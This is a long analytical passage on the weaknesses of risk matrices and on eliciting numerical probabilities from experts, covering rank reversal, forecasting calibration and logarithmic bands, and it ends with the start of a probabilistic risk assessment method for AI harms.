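In rank reversal, a matrix rates the smaller of two risks above the larger. Pickering and Cowley show how easily this happens on a common kind of five-by-five matrix. One risk has likelihood 0.1 and severity 0.5, so its size is 0.05, and the matrix rates it "medium". Another has likelihood 0.05 and severity 0.65, so its size is about 0.03, but the matrix rates it "high". Both likelihoods fall in the lowest row, so the difference in rating depends only on severity.

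Cox's fuel-leak example, which Krisper retells, works the same way with larger numbers. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour. Another spills ten pounds once a week. Over a week, the first fault spills

5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces = 52.5 pounds,

more than five times as much as the second. Under the Department of Defense's 1993 standard, both faults would arguably count as "frequent", although one happens 840 times as often. The ounce is a "negligible" spill, which makes the first fault MEDIUM. The ten pounds are "marginal" or even "critical", which makes the second HIGH. Range compression in the top row has caused the reversal.

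### When severe risks are rare

The matrix does worst when the more severe risks tend to be the less likely ones, which statisticians call a negative correlation. Cox illustrated this with a two-by-two matrix that divides both scales at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are below 0.5, medium if only one is, and high if neither is. He then supposed that every risk satisfies

likelihood = 0.75 − severity.

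The table shows some of these risks.

| Severity | Likelihood | Size | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | low |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | medium |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | medium |

The low risks have severities between 0.25 and 0.5 and sizes from 0.125 to 0.141. Every medium risk is smaller than 0.125, so whenever the matrix rates two risks differently, it ranks them in the wrong order. If the risks are evenly spread along the line, the matrix gives different ratings to 4/9 of the pairs. A manager who followed it and tossed a coin for the ties would rank 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% from tossing a coin for every pair. This is why Cox wrote that matrices can be "worse than useless".

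However, the example depends on likelihood and severity adding up to 0.75. If they add up to 1.25 instead, the correlation is just as negative, but every high risk (0.375 to 0.391) is larger than every medium one (0.25 to 0.375) and the matrix makes no mistakes. The result also depends on the matrix's design. On the five-by-five matrix above, every risk on Cox's original line is green, so the manager learns nothing from the matrix but isn't misled. E. S. Levine, another critic of standard matrices, judged them "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" when the correlation is negative, which fits these cases.

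Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) cite Levine's remark in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* and look for the problem in real data. They expect negative correlations between severity and frequency in many, if not most, uses of a matrix, because safety work makes the most serious accidents rarer. Their test case was infection through blood transfusion in Canada. They collected estimates of how common twelve infections were, mostly among blood donors, from 1987 to 1996. They rated the severity of each infection on five levels, with values from 10 to 100,000, each ten times the one before. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly opposite.

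Even so, the matrix didn't reverse the ranking of any of the twelve risks. Epstein–Barr virus, which it rated medium, had a size of 90, while the largest of the low risks, TT virus, a common infection, had a size of 3. The range compression was large, since the matrix gave the same low rating to risks with sizes from 0.003 to 3. To produce a reversal, Vatanpour and colleagues had to invent four more risks from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these medium, although their sizes of 0.21 and 0.5 were well below that of TT virus.

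This is mildly reassuring about how often the worst case happens, but twelve infections are a small sample. The severity values were the judged levels written as powers of ten, so the test compared the matrix with numbers derived partly from the same ratings. The frequency bands also grew tenfold from level to level, unlike the equal bands in Cox's example. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations should use matrices to inform decisions rather than to make them, and shouldn't abandon them wholesale.

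### Multiplying the level numbers

Many organisations multiply the two level numbers instead of colouring cells by judgement. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority does this in its *General aviation policy framework appendix B*, as does the Business Services Organisation (2026), which supports health and social care in Northern Ireland. The Business Services Organisation then sorts the 14 possible scores of its five-by-five matrix into four grades: low (1–3), moderate (4–6), high (8–12) and extreme (15–25).

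On this matrix, a "rare" catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5 and an "almost certain" negligible event scores 5 × 1 = 5, so both get the grade "moderate". They tie because both scales happen to have five levels, not because anyone found the two risks equally large. If the designers split "possible" into two levels, the almost certain event would score 6 and rank above the catastrophe, though neither risk had changed.

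Stevens's renumbering test predicts this kind of problem. Krisper lists several ways to number five levels, and the choice can change which of two risks ranks higher. The next table compares risk A, which is almost certain but has negligible impact, with risk B, which is unlikely but has moderate impact.

| Numbers for the five levels, lowest to highest | Score of A | Score of B | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
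| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | B |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 | B |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | B |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 × 1 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | A |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (low scores are worse) | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | A |

Doubling every number leaves the ranking unchanged, but the other changes can alter it. If both scales start at 0, any risk at the lowest level of either one scores 0, so a rare catastrophe ties with a rare nuisance. Krisper also lists a scale from −2 to 2. Multiplying on that scale makes no sense, because the rarest and mildest risk would score −2 × −2 = 4, the same as the most likely and most severe.

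Multiplying ratings also shrinks the differences between risks. In one of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-level scales, the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4. He puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year. This correction strengthens his example, because the plane leaks nearly eight times as much as the car and still ranks lower. If the assessors moved the plane's frequency up one level, the plane would score 8, only a third more than the car.

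Adding the numbers doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that a step on one scale counts as much as a step on another. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, adds ratings for how severe an injury would be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how well the driver could control it. A total of 10 puts a part in class D, the strictest, and a total of 9 puts it in class C. According to Krisper, moving from D to C, a difference of one step on one scale, halves the development effort. Yet the standard's examples leave gaps between the steps. One frequency level is for situations that occur "a few times a year" for most drivers and the next is for those that occur at least monthly for an average driver, so it isn't clear where a situation that arises six times a year belongs.

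These are among the 24 problems in Krisper's catalogue, which covers an assessment from choosing what to rate to deciding what to do. Some aren't specific to matrices. Krisper acknowledges that a team using probabilities can also forget an important factor or wait years to learn whether its ratings were right. The lost detail, the arbitrary numbering and the reversals they cause are specific to ordinal scales. Krisper and his colleagues were developing their own quantitative method, so he had a reason to stress the differences between ordinal and quantitative approaches.

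### Matrices in the oil industry

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel checked whether the oil and gas industry uses flawed matrices in practice. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises their paper. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices, 407 of them published since 2000. Of these, 68 recommended matrices as a best practice and also showed one. Removing repeated examples left 30.

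Most of the 30 matrices had inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Range compression could also be enormous. In an example of a typical matrix, the top loss category began at $20 million, so a $20 million loss got the same rating as a $50 billion loss, roughly what BP lost in the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also described three flaws that they believed nobody had reported before. The first is that the ranking depends on the direction of the scores. Twenty-five papers used high numbers for the worst levels and five used low numbers. This choice can reverse the order of two risks, as with risks A and B. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, a report on a talk by Bratvold, mentions a drilling example in which "severe losses" ranked above a blowout until he reversed the scale.

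The second flaw is that rankings depend on where the bands begin and end. The three researchers fixed the first band on each scale and set the widths of the later ones with a multiplier. When they varied the multiplier, the risks changed rank, except when consequences were scored in ascending order. Any method with cut-offs has this weakness to some degree, but Oil IT Journal reports that the industry standards Bratvold discussed give no guidance on it.

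The third flaw is visual distortion. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel borrowed the "lie factor", a measure of how far the sizes in a graphic depart from the sizes in the data. A matrix draws the step from one level to the next as one cell, whether the loss doubles or grows a thousandfold. The three couldn't calculate the factor for any of the 30 papers, because none contained enough numbers. Oil IT Journal reports that Bratvold's team analysed some 1,300 papers and found distortion in all of them, but this conflicts with the more detailed account in JPT, which is probably more reliable.

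The review shows that engineers published flawed matrices as models for others to copy. It can't show how common bad matrices are across the industry, because all 30 papers recommended matrices and printed an example. The three researchers also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

*The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis based on the same 30 papers, says that matrices produce arbitrary decisions and that the problem is inherent in their structure. JPT, more moderately, says that some flaws can be corrected. A designer can recolor inconsistent cells, add levels at the top of the severity scale, and stop multiplying level numbers, which removes the problem of direction. But curves of equal risk will cross the cells in any design. At Bratvold's talk, some practitioners replied that matrices are still good for communication. He answered that simplicity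 shouldn't be the goal and that matrices lead people into the wrong conversation.

### Whether real risks are evenly spread

Defenders can rightly object that real risks are not spread evenly over a grid. Smith, Siefert and Drain (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, give evidence of this from matrices that companies had filled in. Raters clustered their likelihood ratings towards the middle of the scale and systematically raised their severity ratings.

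A matrix is less informative when risks crowd into a few levels. Suppose that 40% of risks fall on the middle level of each scale, 20% on each level next to it and 10% on each end. Two risks then share a level on a given scale 26% of the time. We can rank a pair by order alone when one risk is higher on both scales, and the share of such pairs falls from 32% to 2 × 0.37² = 27%. The correlation between the scales matters much more. With risks spread evenly across the levels, we could rank 80% of pairs by order alone if each risk had the same level on both scales, but none if the order on one scale were exactly the reverse of the other.

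The objection is therefore valid against the particular percentages, including Cox's "less than 10%". But real lists are probably harder to rank than an evenly spread one. Organisations try to fix risks that are both likely and severe, and few people record those that are both unlikely and trivial. The remaining risks tend to be either likely or severe, but not both. When one risk is more likely and another is more severe, the order of their ratings can't show which is greater. The objection also doesn't affect Cox's results about red and green cells, which hold however the risks are spread, although the spread does affect how often the errors occur.

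Talbot, the risk consultant who defends matrices as a tool for triage, also notes correctly that Cox called for caution rather than for abandoning matrices. He complains that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper defines its levels badly, and that the paper lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. Better descriptions would help raters choose the right cell, but they wouldn't help distinguish two very different risks that both belong in the same cell.

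### When a disaster should count for more

A stronger reply is that likelihood multiplied by severity, which Cox uses to judge a matrix, may be the wrong standard. An organisation may care more about one accident that kills a hundred people than about a hundred accidents that kill one person each, because a single disaster can destroy a company or overwhelm a town's hospitals. On this view, a matrix that ranks the risk of a rare disaster above one with greater expected harm may be working as its designers intended.

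In the fuel leak example, suppose the damage from a spill grows with the square of its size, because a large pool of fuel can catch fire while an ounce evaporates. Ten pounds is 160 ounces, so the weekly spill counts for 160² = 25,600, while the 840 small spills count for 1 each, or 840 in total. Under this assumption, the matrix's ranking of the weekly spill first was correct. Any power above about 1.33 gives the same order.

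But some matrices are flawed even if the reply is right. Cox's argument about neighbouring red and green cells needs only a measure of risk that rises smoothly with both likelihood and severity. If severity counts extra, the curves of equal risk still slope downwards, so they cut across the edges of cells. Red cells in the lowest likelihood row also remain a problem if that row goes down to zero, because even a terrible disaster matters very little when its probability is close enough to zero. An organisation could defend such a cell only by saying that it won't tolerate any chance of the disaster.

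In Cox's two-by-two example, with risks spread evenly along the line, squaring severity corrects only about a fifth of the reversed pairs. A medium risk with severity 0.6 and likelihood 0.15 now scores 0.054, more than the 0.041 of a low risk with severity 0.3 and likelihood 0.45. But medium risks that are frequent and mild still score below every low risk, and squaring severity lowers them further relative to the low risks.

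The defence also works only if the extra weight on large accidents is deliberate. Designers who want it should state how many small accidents they would accept to avoid one large one, so that others can check whether the cells follow that choice. Cox similarly wrote that matrices need careful explanations of the judgements built into them. The defence also does not justify range compression at the top of the scale, because an organisation that gives disasters more weight than their expected harm has the most reason to distinguish a $20 million loss from a $50 billion one.

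## The case for asking experts for numbers

Asking experts for a probability and an amount of harm is the direct way to get the information that ordinal ratings leave out. Advocates argue that words mislead readers, that experts often know more than a scale with a few levels can record, and that people can learn to make numerical estimates and check their accuracy. However, most of their evidence concerns events far more common than the accidents in the lower rows of a matrix.

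### How people read "very unlikely"

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. Their written advice gave the plan "a fair chance of success", which President Kennedy took to mean favourable odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, use the episode as an example of vague wording that led to a disastrous decision.

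The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, tries to prevent such misunderstandings by giving each of its probability terms an official range. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether this works. In the study, 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each one, they gave their best estimate of the probability the panel meant, and the lowest and highest values it could have meant.

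One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the panel's table of terms and bands at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the term in every sentence, with one group shown the official band and the other a narrower one. The table below pools the results of the first two groups, and separately those of the last two.

| Term | Official band | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, range beside the word |
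|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the official definitions, and the median reader who saw only the words did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Access to the official table helped only a little. Of the people who had it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that lay wholly within the official band, compared with 3% of those who didn't. Putting the numbers in the sentence worked better, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official bands from 53% to 41%. But even when the sentence gave a range below 10%, more than half of the readers put "very unlikely" above 10%.

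The words didn't reliably convey an order either. Without numbers in the text, 64% of the readers put at least one pair of terms the wrong way round, and with numbers 50% still did. The wording of the sentences may explain some of these errors. To get enough uses of "unlikely", Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences, and three became double negatives, including one saying it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent. A reader who misses the "not" will answer near the wrong end of the scale. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, which suggests that the double negatives didn't matter much.

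A much larger survey, described in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), produced the same pattern in nearly 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, the public took the terms to be closer to 50% than the panel intended. Most people read "very likely" as about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works, and adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Budescu also blames the panel's choice of bands. When he and others derived new bands from how Americans use the words, about 40% of British and Australian estimates fell within them, compared with 26% for the official bands.

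Choosing more numerate readers may not help. In *Words or Numbers?* (2025), 149 people assigned numbers to similar terms. Their scores on a numeracy test made no consistent difference, but older people tended to give more extreme numbers.

These experiments are strong evidence against expressing probabilities in words alone. They are weaker evidence for asking experts for numbers, because they tested the people who read probabilities, not the people who supply them. The successful format also kept the words and added a numerical range, which is closer to a matrix with numerical bands than to a list of exact probabilities.

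### Scoring a probability

A forecaster's calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Checking it takes many events, because a single event can't show whether a forecast of 20% was good. If a well-calibrated engineer gives each of 50 pumps a 20% chance of failing within a year, about ten should fail.

Good calibration isn't enough, though. Suppose two engineers forecast failures for the same ten pumps, and two pumps then fail. The first engineer gives every pump a 20% chance of failing. The second gives 50% to four pumps, including the two that fail, and 0% to the other six. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second engineer's forecasts are more useful because they let the maintenance crew focus on four pumps instead of ten.

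The Brier score captures this difference. Count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the forecast, square the result and average over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. The first engineer scores

(2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16,

and the second scores

(4 × 0.5² + 6 × 0²) / 10 = 0.10.

Someone who answers 50% every time always scores 0.25.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the first engineer believes a pump has a 20% chance of failing, she expects a score of 0.16 when she reports 20%, and 0.20 when she reports 0% or 40%. Nobody can score the word "unlikely" this way without first turning it into a number.

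### What rounding throws away

Friedman and colleagues used Brier scores to measure how much information coarse levels lose. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

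The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bands and moved every forecast to the middle of its band. With three bands, for example, a forecast of 95% became 83.3%. They then recalculated the Brier score for each question. The table gives the median increase in the score, so higher percentages mean a greater loss of accuracy. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in each year.

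| Forecasters | Median score before rounding | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.121 | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.162 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.100 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' losses look dramatic partly because their scores were close to zero. Rounding to three bands turns a forecast of 1% into 16.7%. If the event doesn't happen, the score rises from 0.0001 to 0.028, about 280 times higher but still low. For most people, seven bands were nearly as good as exact percentages. The loss from five bands, the usual number in a risk matrix, presumably lies between the losses from three and seven.

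Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bands into which forecasts could be rounded without a measurable loss of accuracy. The average for superforecasters was 11.3. Their regression implies only about 3.6 for a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster. That figure is probably too low, because a small loss is hard to detect in one person's forecasts. When the researchers pooled everyone's forecasts on each question, the average was 6.1, and 42% of the questions required more than seven bands.

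The researchers set aside near-certain forecasts from the last two weeks of a question and split the rest into three groups by how far ahead they looked. Rounding generally reduced accuracy in every group, so the losses didn't come only from easy questions that were about to close. But forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, so we can't tell from the tournament whether anyone can make such fine distinctions about the next ten years.

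The study also simulated vague language instead of collecting it, since every forecaster gave a percentage. Friedman and colleagues reply that analysts who choose a term must already decide where their judgement falls on the number line. That is doubtful for people who think in words from the start.

For risk matrices, the most important results concern the lowest of the seven bands, from 0% to 14%. When the researchers replaced all forecasts in this band with its midpoint, the superforecasters' median score got 32% worse. Across all forecasters, the median score got 0.5% better but the mean got 3.4% worse, so the evidence is mixed. At best, ordinary forecasters' distinctions between low probabilities contained little information. Yet four of the five likelihood levels in the Department of Defense's 1993 standard lie entirely below 10%, so nearly all the likelihood distinctions in its matrix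 fall within this band.

### Training and structured elicitation

The tournament results suggest that people can learn to make finer distinctions. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of training on topics such as common biases and base rates (how often similar events have happened before), and some to teams. Both groups could use about half to two thirds of a band more than other people with similar scores. Education and numeracy made no clear difference. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also reviewed research and concluded in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* that calibration improves quickly and measurably with practice.

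An organisation that wants numbers from several experts can follow a structured protocol, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining their judgements. One example is IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate).

1. The experts investigate the question on their own. Each privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, with reasons.
2. A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts discuss their evidence and how they understood the question. They don't have to agree.
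3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. The facilitator aggregates the second estimates, usually by taking their average.

Answering privately keeps people from just following the most senior person in the room. Discussion can expose misunderstandings, such as one expert thinking of a single truck and another of the whole fleet. Asking for the extremes before the best guess makes experts consider how they might be wrong.

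Combining experts' estimates requires care when probabilities are small. If three experts say 0.1% and a fourth says 10%, the ordinary average is about 2.6%, nearly all of which comes from the fourth expert's estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 0.3%, or about one-eighth of the ordinary average.

This takes far more work than choosing levels. For a register of 24 risks, each expert would give three values for the likelihood of each risk and three for its severity, and would do this twice. That makes 288 numbers instead of 48 levels. Triage alone would rarely justify that effort.

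Some experts also struggle to give probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes three attempts to get them from specialists in cancer of the oesophagus. When the doctors were given a line marked 0, 0.5 and 1, they felt they had little to go by and seemed to space their marks to look neat. When they were asked to picture a hundred patients with certain characteristics, they found it hard or impossible because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. The third method used imaginary lotteries, which the doctors often found very hard to imagine because the situations represented were rare or unethical.

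### Confidence without better decisions

The management consultant Douglas Hubbard makes a more serious criticism, that ordinal scores make people feel they have dealt with a risk when they haven't. In eWEEK's *Getting More Precise at Risk Assessment* (2003), he compared risk scales of "1 to 5" to a placebo. He and Dylan Evans developed the argument in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010), where they say the benefit users see in scoring methods is probably an illusion in most cases. A team that has spent two days scoring and ranking its risks will feel more confident whether or not its decisions have improved.

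This is plausible, but their article reviews other people's research. They didn't run a trial comparing the decisions of teams that used scores with those of teams that used probabilities. Hubbard also sells quantitative methods, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

His better argument is to ask whether an organisation would know if its risk management method didn't work, a question that Eight to Late repeats in a review of his book. A team that rates a hazard "medium" can rarely be wrong, whatever happens. But if it gives twenty hazards a 10% chance each and nine of them happen, it learns that its estimates are too low.

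Numbers can create false confidence too. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Using numbers to estimate probabilities worsened the professionals' overconfidence, especially among those who were least accurate. An organisation that asks untrained staff for exact probabilities could therefore do worse than one that asks for levels. However, people who were given numerical probabilities, rather than asked to estimate them, were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information.

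Giving a range reduces the danger that an estimate will look more certain than it is, and readers notice how wide the range is. In Budescu's Illinois experiment, people who saw the official band beside "very likely" thought the panel could have meant values spanning 23 percentage points, compared with 11 points for people who saw a narrower band.

### Probabilities too small to check

For very rare events, the form of the question can greatly change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022, also surveyed educated members of the public. When asked for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, respondents gave a median answer of 5%. When asked for odds in the form "1 in X", they gave a median of 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

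The two versions also gave different examples of probabilities, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from the odds format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader suggested testing this by showing very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, as percentages and common ones, such as a die landing on five, as odds. If the examples caused the gap, swapping them should reverse it.

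There is separate evidence that the format of an estimate matters. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "1 in 20" as a greater risk than "5%". Someone who wants to convey that extinction is very unlikely may therefore give a much smaller probability when asked for odds than when asked for a percentage. Tiny probabilities are also awkward to write as percentages. For example, 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%.

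An employee of the institute commented that the size of the gap had surprised the team, but expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly had settled views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but it is a guess. Another reader pointed out that an effect hundreds of times smaller than the public's would still change the estimates enormously.

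Feedback can't correct such errors quickly. Suppose one expert gives a type of accident a 1% chance per plant per year and another gives it 0.1%. If the second expert is right, the first one's expected Brier score is worse by only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. To reject the 1% estimate with the usual 5% chance of error, we would need about 300 plant-years without an accident, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To test an estimate of one in a million the same way, we would need about three million plant-years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore consider ordinary forecasting tournaments poorly suited to the most extreme risks.

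Thirty-eight of the short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near term accuracy* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on them, and that both groups clearly beat the public. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who gave those events a 0.1% chance would have scored nearly the same as one who gave them 1%.

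Agreement between forecasters can't replace feedback. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, warns in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the truth may lie outside the range of forecasts. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* points out that some participants gave extinction a probability of exactly zero. They probably meant "astronomically low", but anyone who uses the figure to calculate expected harm will get zero, however many people might die.

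### Detail against noise

Whether an exact estimate is worth having depends on how large the expert's error is compared with the width of the band that would replace it. Suppose we round each estimate to the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step has the same length. If estimates are evenly spread within the bands and the rounding is unrelated to the expert's own errors, the two kinds of error combine as follows. Here *s* is the expert's typical error and *w* the width of the band, both in powers of ten:

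total error = √(*s*² + *w*²/12).

The table converts the results back into factors. An error of "3 times" means the estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of three.

| Expert's typical error | After rounding to a tenfold band | After rounding to a thousandfold band |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 7.7 times |
| 3 times | 3.6 times | 9.7 times |
| 10 times | 11 times | 21 times |

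An engineer with good failure records might be in the top row, where even a tenfold band adds more error than the engineer's own estimate does. A tenfold band adds very little error for an expert who is typically wrong by a factor of ten, but a thousandfold band, such as "remote" in the Department of Defense's 1993 standard, still doubles that expert's error.

Under these assumptions rounding never helps, so an organisation might as well collect the number and round it later if it wants levels. But the assumptions fail if people's errors are systematic. Rounding can improve overconfident people's estimates by pulling them back from the extremes, which may be why it slightly improved the median score for the tournament's lowest forecasts. Asking for a number can also create errors, as the experiments with security professionals suggest.

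Where outcomes are available, analysts can measure the errors instead of guessing their size. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* proposes finding the point beyond which further digits in a set of forecasts are only noise, and measuring it in bits instead of percentage points. A logarithmic unit suits risk work because going from 1% to 2% doubles expected harm, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes it. A company with several years of forecasts about pump failures could round them more and more coarsely until their accuracy scores got worse, then use the coarsest scale that didn't lower the scores.

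That test needs events that happen often enough to count. For a disaster that has never happened, the expert's error is unknown and could be far wider than any band. Choosing a level doesn't remove that error, because the bands printed on a scale can steer raters just as the examples in a survey can. An expert might call the same disaster "remote" on one scale and "improbable" on another only because the designers put the lowest band in a different place. In such cases it is more honest for the expert to give a wide range, with reasons, than a level or a single figure. If the range runs from one in a thousand to one in ten million, the expected harm at the high end is ten thousand times that at the low end.

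## The case for keeping the matrix and tying its levels to numbers

Some reformers accept much of the criticism of ordinal levels but want to keep the matrix. They propose a numerical band for every level on both axes, so that "unlikely" means, say, a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Experts still only have to choose a level, and readers can work out roughly how large each risk is. The accuracy of this estimate depends mainly on how the bands grow from one level to the next.

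### Logarithmic scales

A likelihood scale with five equal bands puts everything below 20% in its lowest row. A risk of 1 in 10 and a risk of 1 in 10 million get the same level, although most serious accidents have likelihoods between the two. A logarithmic scale avoids this because each band starts at a fixed multiple of the one below. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, matrices with numerical axes usually have logarithmic ones, and neighbouring bands are typically ten times apart.

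Levine (2012) uses a hypothetical example in *Improving risk matrices* to argue that logarithmic axes separate hazards better when their sizes vary widely. He also finds that these axes make the risks easier to sort into categories. On linear axes, risks of equal expected harm lie on a curve, and Cox's theorem relies on such curves cutting across cells. On logarithmic axes, the curve becomes a straight diagonal line because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The line still cuts through cells, but a designer can colour the matrix in diagonal stripes that follow it.

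### Adding level numbers

The table below gives two invented scales with tenfold bands. The probabilities are for a ten-year period. Jensen and Hansen give 20 years or 10,000 uses as other options.

| Level | Probability within ten years | Deaths if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
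| 4 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 to 1 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

One step up on either scale multiplies expected harm by about ten. The level numbers therefore behave like exponents, and adding them approximates multiplying the quantities. Multiplying the level numbers would be a mistake, because a risk with levels 1 and 5 would score 5 and a risk with levels 3 and 3 would score 9, even though both cover the same range of expected harm.

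If *s* is the sum of the two levels, the expected number of deaths lies between

10ˢ⁻⁷ and 10ˢ⁻⁵.

A sum of 6 means between 0.1 and 10 expected deaths, a sum of 7 means between 1 and 100, and a sum of 8 means between 10 and 1,000. Each cell spans a hundredfold range, and the ranges for neighbouring sums overlap.

The overlap allows rank reversals, in which the smaller risk gets the higher sum. Suppose a dam has a 0.8% chance of a failure that would kill 900 people, and a chemical plant has a 1.2% chance of an explosion that would kill 120. The dam has levels 3 and 3, for a sum of 6, and the plant has levels 4 and 3, for a sum of 7. But the dam's expected deaths are 7.2 and the plant's are 1.44. A risk with a sum of 8 has at least 10 expected deaths, so it could not be smaller than the dam's. Risks whose sums differ by two or more are always ranked in the right order.

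Reversals between neighbouring sums are also rare and limited in size. If risks are evenly spread within their bands on the logarithmic scale, the chance of a reversal is 1 in 24, the same as the chance that four random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 3. When a reversal occurs, the risk ranked lower is at most ten times as large as the one ranked higher.

On a five-by-five matrix with risks spread evenly over the cells, adding each risk's two level numbers gives sums at least two apart for 60.8% of pairs, one apart for 25.6% and equal for 13.6%. Only about 1% of all pairs are put in the wrong order. Levels without bands could determine the order of 32% of pairs, and five equal bands could do so for 54%, though the 54% figure assumed an even spread on a linear scale.

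With tenfold bands, readers can also work out how many low risks equal a medium one, which they can't do with a purely ordinal matrix. About ten risks whose levels sum to 5 equal one whose levels sum to 6. The matrix can also meet Cox's first two conditions without turning most of its cells green. One diagonal stripe of yellow is enough to make every red risk larger than every green one, and a second yellow stripe keeps red and green cells from touching at their corners.

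This works only if the steps on both scales are tenfold. If each severity level were a hundred times worse than the last, a step in severity would have to count as two steps in likelihood.

### A version for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies numerical bands to harms from general-purpose AI systems. The method draws on probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use to estimate how likely a chain of failures is and how much damage it would do. Those engineers often have failure records for each component, but AI assessors mostly don't, so the method has them give bands rather than exact probabilities.

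Assessors go through a list of a system's capabilities, its areas of knowledge, its connections to the outside world and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they write scenarios that describe step by step how the AI system could lead to harm. They give each scenario one of six harm severity levels (HSL) and one of nine likelihood levels (LL), then use the two to look up a risk level from 0 to 9. The next table shows the published lower limits of the severity levels for three kinds of harm, with one example each.

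| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash |
| HSL-2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
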